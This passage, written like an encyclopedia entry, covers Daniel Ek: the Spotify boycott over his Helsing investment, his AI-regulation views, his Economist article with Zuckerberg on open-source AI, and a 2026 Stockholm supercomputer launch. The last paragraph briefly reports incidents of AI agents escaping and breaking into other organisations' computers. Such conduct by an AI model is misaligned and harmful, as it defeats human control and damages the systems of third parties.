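Deerhoof also mentioned reports that Helsing's weapons had been used against Gaza. Helsing denied this in September 2025, saying that its technology went to European countries for deterrence and for defence against Russia "in Ukraine only". EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact-check by the association of European public broadcasters, found no evidence of a direct link between Helsing and operations in Israel. It attributes the belief partly to overlapping protests. Massive Attack, for instance, announced in one post that they were withdrawing their music from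 all streaming services in Israel over Gaza and from Spotify everywhere over Helsing. The band said the two decisions were unconnected, but many readers linked them. In Spain, activists sprayed red paint on a shop of the football club FC Barcelona, which Spotify sponsors, believing that Israel used Helsing's weapons.

Musicians also objected to Spotify's pay. Jamie Stewart of Xiu Xiu told the American broadcaster NPR that Spotify "has not done anything good for bands", according to Michigan Public's *Musicians keep leaving Spotify in protest of CEO's defense investments* (2025). Low pay also meant that bands had less income to lose by leaving. Deerhoof called the decision pretty easy because it earned a lot more from touring. Will Anderson of Hotline TNT sold over 300 copies of an album during a 24-hour livestream and said this brought in more profit than the band usually made in months on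 Spotify. Stewart, however, expected to miss the money and thought Spotify would not notice.

Stewart was probably right. Spotify divides royalties by share of listening, so when a band leaves and its fans play something else, the band's share goes to other musicians and Spotify loses nothing. Spotify loses money only if people cancel their subscriptions, and too few did so for the effect to show in its accounts. In the third quarter of 2025, it had 12 per cent more subscribers than a year earlier. Spotify said that Ek's handover had nothing to do with the controversy.

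### Whether streaming money pays for weapons

Prima Materia made the investment in Helsing, and Spotify is not among Helsing's named investors. There is no sign that any of Spotify's revenue has gone to Helsing. Xiu Xiu's statement that "Spotify uses music money to invest in AI war drones" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Stereogum's *Massive Attack Removing Catalog From Spotify* (2025) quotes a comment making this point, which an employee posted from Spotify's account for artists under Massive Attack's announcement: "Spotify and Helsing are two totally separate companies."

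Complete Music Update (2025), a trade newsletter, called that reply "kind of irrelevant", which is partly fair. Massive Attack had written that fans' money and musicians' work "ultimately" fund such weapons, by which they meant through Ek's private wealth. Ek sold more than $800 million worth of Spotify shares between mid-2023 and the end of April 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide. Other investors bought the shares, so the money never passed through Spotify's accounts, but they paid that much because hundreds of millions of people listen to music on Spotify. Seven weeks after the last of these sales, Prima Materia led Helsing's €600 million round.

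Nobody has published how Ek funded his investment in Helsing, and he had other investments to pay for. But Spotify shares made up most of his fortune, so most of the money very likely came from them, directly or indirectly.

In September 2025 the stock market valued Spotify at about seven times its yearly revenue. An average subscriber brings in some €55 a year, so by a rough calculation each one supported €400 of the company's value. If Ek still owned the 9 per cent that he held in 2018, his share of that would be about €36, but he has sold shares since, so the true figure is probably lower. This is a one-time value on paper, not a yearly payment, and it would reach Helsing only if Ek sold the shares and invested the proceeds there.

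Massive Attack's version of the claim therefore correctly describes where Ek's money came from, while Xiu Xiu's does not. Whether this is a reason to leave Spotify depends on how responsible people are for what others do with money they helped them earn. Seth Hubbard, who runs Xiu Xiu's record label, told NPR that a lot looks problematic when you examine these companies, and asked, "And then where do you draw the line?" The singer Kadhja Bonet went further than most and decided to keep all future releases off Apple, Amazon, Deezer and YouTube as well as Spotify.

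## How Ek came to speak about AI

Ek speaks about AI as someone who ran a company that depends on it and who invests in companies that build it. He is not an AI researcher, and he does not run a laboratory that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Politicians and journalists ask him what Europe should do because he is one of the few Europeans to have founded a very large internet company.

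Spotify uses machine learning mainly to predict what each listener will want to hear next. At its investor day in May 2026, Spotify (2026) described a proprietary "Large Taste Model" fed by 3.4 trillion signals about listeners' taste every day. Ek no longer presents such plans himself. Söderström, one of his successors, told investors in October 2026 that Spotify was well placed for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, as Yildirim reported in *Spotify Claims It Is 'Unusually Well-Positioned' for an Agentic AI Takeover* (2026).

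Ek had lobbied politicians and regulators before he took up AI. In 2016 he and Lorentzon wrote an open letter to Sweden's politicians about Stockholm's housing shortage, the tax on employees' stock options and the lack of programming lessons in schools. They warned that Spotify might create its new jobs abroad if these problems weren't fixed. Ek also spent five years pressing the EU to regulate Apple's rules for iPhone apps more strictly. Apple's own music service competes with Spotify. The dispute ended in March 2024, when the EU fined Apple $1.84 billion, as Hetzner reported in *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek takes aim at Apple in video message* (2024).

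### AI and music

The public argument about AI reached Spotify in April 2023, when "Heart on My Sleeve", a song by someone calling himself ghostwriter that used AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, went viral on the service. Ek told investors that month that the technology could be "huge for creativity", but acknowledged that the song raised new copyright problems. In September he told the BBC that Spotify would not ban music made with AI, though he admitted the subject was "tricky". *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek warns laws trying to regulate AI* (Hogg, 2023) adds that Spotify was then testing voice imitation to translate podcasts into other languages in a voice like the presenter's.

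In May 2024 Ek wrote on social media that the cost of creating content was now "close to zero". Musicians, who pay for instruments and studios and put in their own time, were furious, and Fortune reported that he tried to walk the remark back. The post did not mention AI, though people have since read it as a comment on AI. Ek was wondering which ideas last and which are soon forgotten, and he cited the Stoic philosopher and emperor Marcus Aurelius as an example. He later conceded that he had been vague about what he meant by content.

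A year later he did talk about AI. He said in Stockholm in May 2025 that it would encourage more people to make music and was not a threat to the industry, according to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

The first half of this is very likely true, since people who cannot play or sing can now produce a finished song. The second half depends on how one defines the industry. More songs do not raise Spotify's royalty bill, but the company divides royalties by listening, so time spent on machine-made songs reduces working musicians' share. Ek could therefore be right about the industry as a whole without giving musicians much reassurance.

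### The article with Mark Zuckerberg

In 2023, Ek thought AI was changing too fast for lawmakers. He told the Financial Times that "AI capabilities six months ago are not going to be the same" in a year or two, and that laws written then would soon be out of date. This is an argument for waiting or for laws that are easy to revise, but it could equally support general rules that do not depend on the details of the technology.

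He made a fuller case on 21 August 2024 in The Economist, together with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg and Ek (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Some companies have access to the best AI and others do not. Open-source AI narrows the gap. By this they mean models "whose weights are released publicly with a permissive licence". The weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run the model without asking its maker.
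2. Open models are also cheap to build on, and they give institutions more control over their data.
3. Europe has more open-source developers than America, so it stands to gain a great deal.
4. Overlapping rules and inconsistent guidance on how to follow them are holding these developers back.
5. The EU should therefore simplify its rules and enforce them in the same way everywhere. It should regulate "known harms", but "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" will stifle innovation.

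The third step is weaker than it looks, because having many developers helps a region use AI, but training a leading model also takes a great deal of money and computing power. Zuckerberg and Ek themselves note that many of Europe's best AI specialists choose to work elsewhere.

The gap between the last two steps is larger, because rules can be inconsistent without being premature. The only law the article discusses by name is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which had applied since 2018. Zuckerberg and Ek complain that national regulators cannot agree on how to apply it. That may be a fair complaint, but it has little to do with theoretical harms. The article never mentions the EU AI Act, which had come into force that same month and sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. That law would have been the natural example of regulating in advance.

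### Meta's grievances and Spotify's

Both concrete examples in the article concern Meta. Regulators had told Meta to delay training its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta said it would not release its next Llama model, which could interpret images, in Europe. Zuckerberg and Ek warn that the best models will then reflect little of Europe's languages and culture, and that Europeans will be left with AI "built for someone else".

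They say the delay happened "not because any law has been violated" but because the regulators had not agreed how to proceed. Yet the regulators had to decide precisely whether training on people's posts would violate the law. Meta also had a poor record with them, including a single GDPR fine of more than a billion euros. Meta itself chose to withhold Llama, though it blamed the regulatory uncertainty.

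Spotify's part of the article is much vaguer. It says that early investment in AI made Spotify what it is, and that open-source AI might help more artists to be discovered. It gives no example of anything European rules had stopped Spotify from doing.

Ek may have signed the article partly because he and Zuckerberg are old friends. According to Fortune (2024), they met at a barbecue in 2008 through Sean Parker, an early figure at both Facebook and Spotify, and talked about using Facebook's feed to make Spotify more social. Zuckerberg also benefited, since a complaint about European law sounds better coming from a successful European than from an American company with a billion-euro fine. But there is no reason to think Ek was merely lending his name, since he had been saying for years that Europe needed more large technology companies, and the article repeats this at length.

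In September 2024 Spotify and Meta joined other companies, researchers and industry bodies in an open letter asking privacy regulators for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" on training AI with European data (quoted in Fortune, *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU’s decision-making on AI and data privacy*, 2024). The letter repeats only the complaint about the GDPR, which was the better-supported half of the earlier article.

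### Rules for Apple but not for AI

Two days after the article appeared, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called it muddled in *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait* (2024). He points out that Ek enthusiastically supported the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest platforms, because it restrained Apple. The law also applies to Meta, so Ek and his co-author could hardly agree about it, and they leave it out of their article. Siegler sums up Ek's position as "regulation for thee, but not for me", and adds that Spotify, by many accounts, has well over half of the European music streaming market but is not subject to the same rules.

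Siegler actually shares Ek's dislike of early AI regulation. His complaint is that Ek's record undercuts the argument.

The obvious reply is that the article distinguishes known harms from theoretical ones. Apple's treatment of Spotify had gone on for years and Spotify could document it, whereas in 2024 many of the feared effects of AI had yet to happen. On this reading, Ek consistently wants regulators to act on evidence. But the DMA bars large platforms from certain conduct in advance, so that regulators need not prove the damage case by case, as they had spent years doing with Apple. Siegler similarly writes that the EU would say it should have regulated Apple before the harm was known.

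How long regulators can safely wait depends on the harm. If an app store overcharges its customers, a regulator can fine the company later and order it to stop. But once people have downloaded a model's published weights, its maker cannot take them back, whatever people do with them. A supporter of open models could still argue that the benefits outweigh the dangers or that the dangers are exaggerated, but Zuckerberg and Ek argue neither. They also do not say which harms they consider theoretical or how much evidence they would need to count a harm as known.

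### What counts as open source

The second objection came from potential allies. On 22 August 2024, the day after the article, the Open Source Initiative, an industry body, issued a draft definition of open-source AI that would require a developer to publish a model's weights, its source code and enough information about its training data for others to copy the model. Llama did not qualify, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*. Meta published the weights but not the data, and its licence restricted how people could use the model.

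Ali Farhadi, whose non-profit institute had released a much more open model called OLMo, was friendly about Llama ("we cherish them") but said that such models "are just not open source". Stefano Maffulli, the head of the Open Source Initiative, accused Zuckerberg of bullying the industry. The AI Act makes exceptions for open-source models, and Maffulli suspected Meta of calling Llama open source to get lighter treatment.

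Meta replied that openness is a matter of degree, and that only a few models met the definition, none of them among the best. Zuckerberg and Ek had partly protected themselves by giving their own definition, which does not mention training data. But their definition requires a permissive licence, and it is doubtful that Llama, the article's main example, meets even that requirement, given its restrictions.

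This does not matter for some of their argument. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to another company, needs the weights but can manage without the training data. It weakens the claim about power more, because if nobody else can rebuild the model, everyone who relies on it has to hope that its maker will publish the next one. Meta's decision to keep the new Llama out of Europe illustrated this. Siegler thought that Ek should have written the article with Mistral, a French company that also publishes models, and at least on this point Mistral would have been a more convincing partner.

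Meta did become less dependable. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. A year earlier he had said that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). Then in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models designed to run on a laptop. In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg argued for American open-source AI and complained about American restrictions (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

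The EU has moved some way towards Ek's position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, and making it easier under the GDPR to train AI on personal data. The EU now also has an Open Source Strategy. *Europe and Open Source AI*, a policy paper from August 2026, treats the case for European support of open-source AI as settled and says the question now is how to build what Europe needs for it.

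### What Ek wants from Europe

Ek spoke at greater length about Europe in November 2025, on Mathias Döpfner's podcast. Döpfner, the chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, opened by saying that Europe had too little growth, too much regulation and no important role in AI. Ek did not accept the gloomy tone. He said Europe had the talent but had failed to build software and internet companies on the scale of America's and China's, and that it should now aim for whatever came next.

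When Döpfner asked what had to change, Ek began with money for research and development, according to the transcript *Spotify CEO Daniel Ek* (2025). He said that banks used to finance risky new businesses until regulation pushed them out of that role, and that stock markets now reward companies that spend sparingly. He proposed that Europeans put 1 per cent of their 33 trillion in savings into innovation, which he said would more than double the continent's venture capital.

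One per cent would be 330 billion, more than three hundred times what Ek had pledged to European start-ups. He also said that Europe's savings were about ten times America's. That cannot be right in any ordinary sense, because it would put American savings at about 3.3 trillion dollars, and Americans hold several times that in bank deposits alone. The proposal does not rely on the comparison, but it does require savers to accept losses. Many of them keep their money in the bank because they want it to be safe, and Northvolt, in which Ek had invested, had gone bankrupt.

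Ek thought the deeper problem was mentality. He said that Europeans overestimate what can go wrong and underestimate what can go right, and that after twenty years at Spotify he regretted the things he had not done more than his mistakes. He asked the media to tell more success stories, citing ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, as an example.

Ek said he could take risks because he knew he would not end up on the street if he failed, whereas American founders like to say that they had to succeed or end up there. His mother worked in a kindergarten and had little money, but he could always go home to her, and he had once come close to claiming welfare. This explanation is somewhat at odds with the usual businessman's complaint about Europe, because he credits the welfare state with making Spotify possible.

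Ek also argued for investing in AI and new defence technology, according to MD MEETS's summary of its podcast, *Spotify Founder Daniel Ek*. He has money in both, so the advice suits his interests as well as his convictions. The summary mentions financial technology as a field where smart regulation shows that Europe can lead, which suggests he objects to particular rules rather than to regulation in general.

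### Stockholm, October 2026

On 15 October 2026 Ek appeared in a Stockholm concert hall with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, for the launch of Sferical One, a supercomputer with 1,152 Nvidia processors. It cost more than a billion kronor and was built for a group of large Swedish companies. The owners include Saab, one of Helsing's investors. In Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026), the head of the operating company explains that the owners can use the machine for sensitive work because it is in Sweden and the data never leaves the country.

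Nvidia's account of the event, published by DIGITIMES as *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026), quotes Ek as saying that almost every week his company learned something it had thought impossible. "I never thought I'd experience it at this pace," he said. He told the audience that the change would come to their industries too, even if they could not see it yet.

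In 2023 Ek had doubted that laws could keep up with AI because it was moving so fast, but in Stockholm he gave that speed as a reason for companies to hurry. Many people who worry about AI conclude that its speed may leave society too little time to correct its mistakes. Ek does not address this concern in his quoted remarks. His article with Zuckerberg does not discuss extreme risks or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hogg's 2023 article reporting Ek's views on regulation also described a statement by more than 300 experts that AI might wipe out humanity, but it included no response from Ek. In his statements on Helsing, Ek does not say how much control a person should keep over a weapon.

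Huang did get the question in Stockholm, after incidents in which AI agents had escaped and broken into other organisations' computers. He told reporters that the methods for containing agents were well known, and that engineers had to build AI safety because nobody could hope, dream or regulate their way to it.
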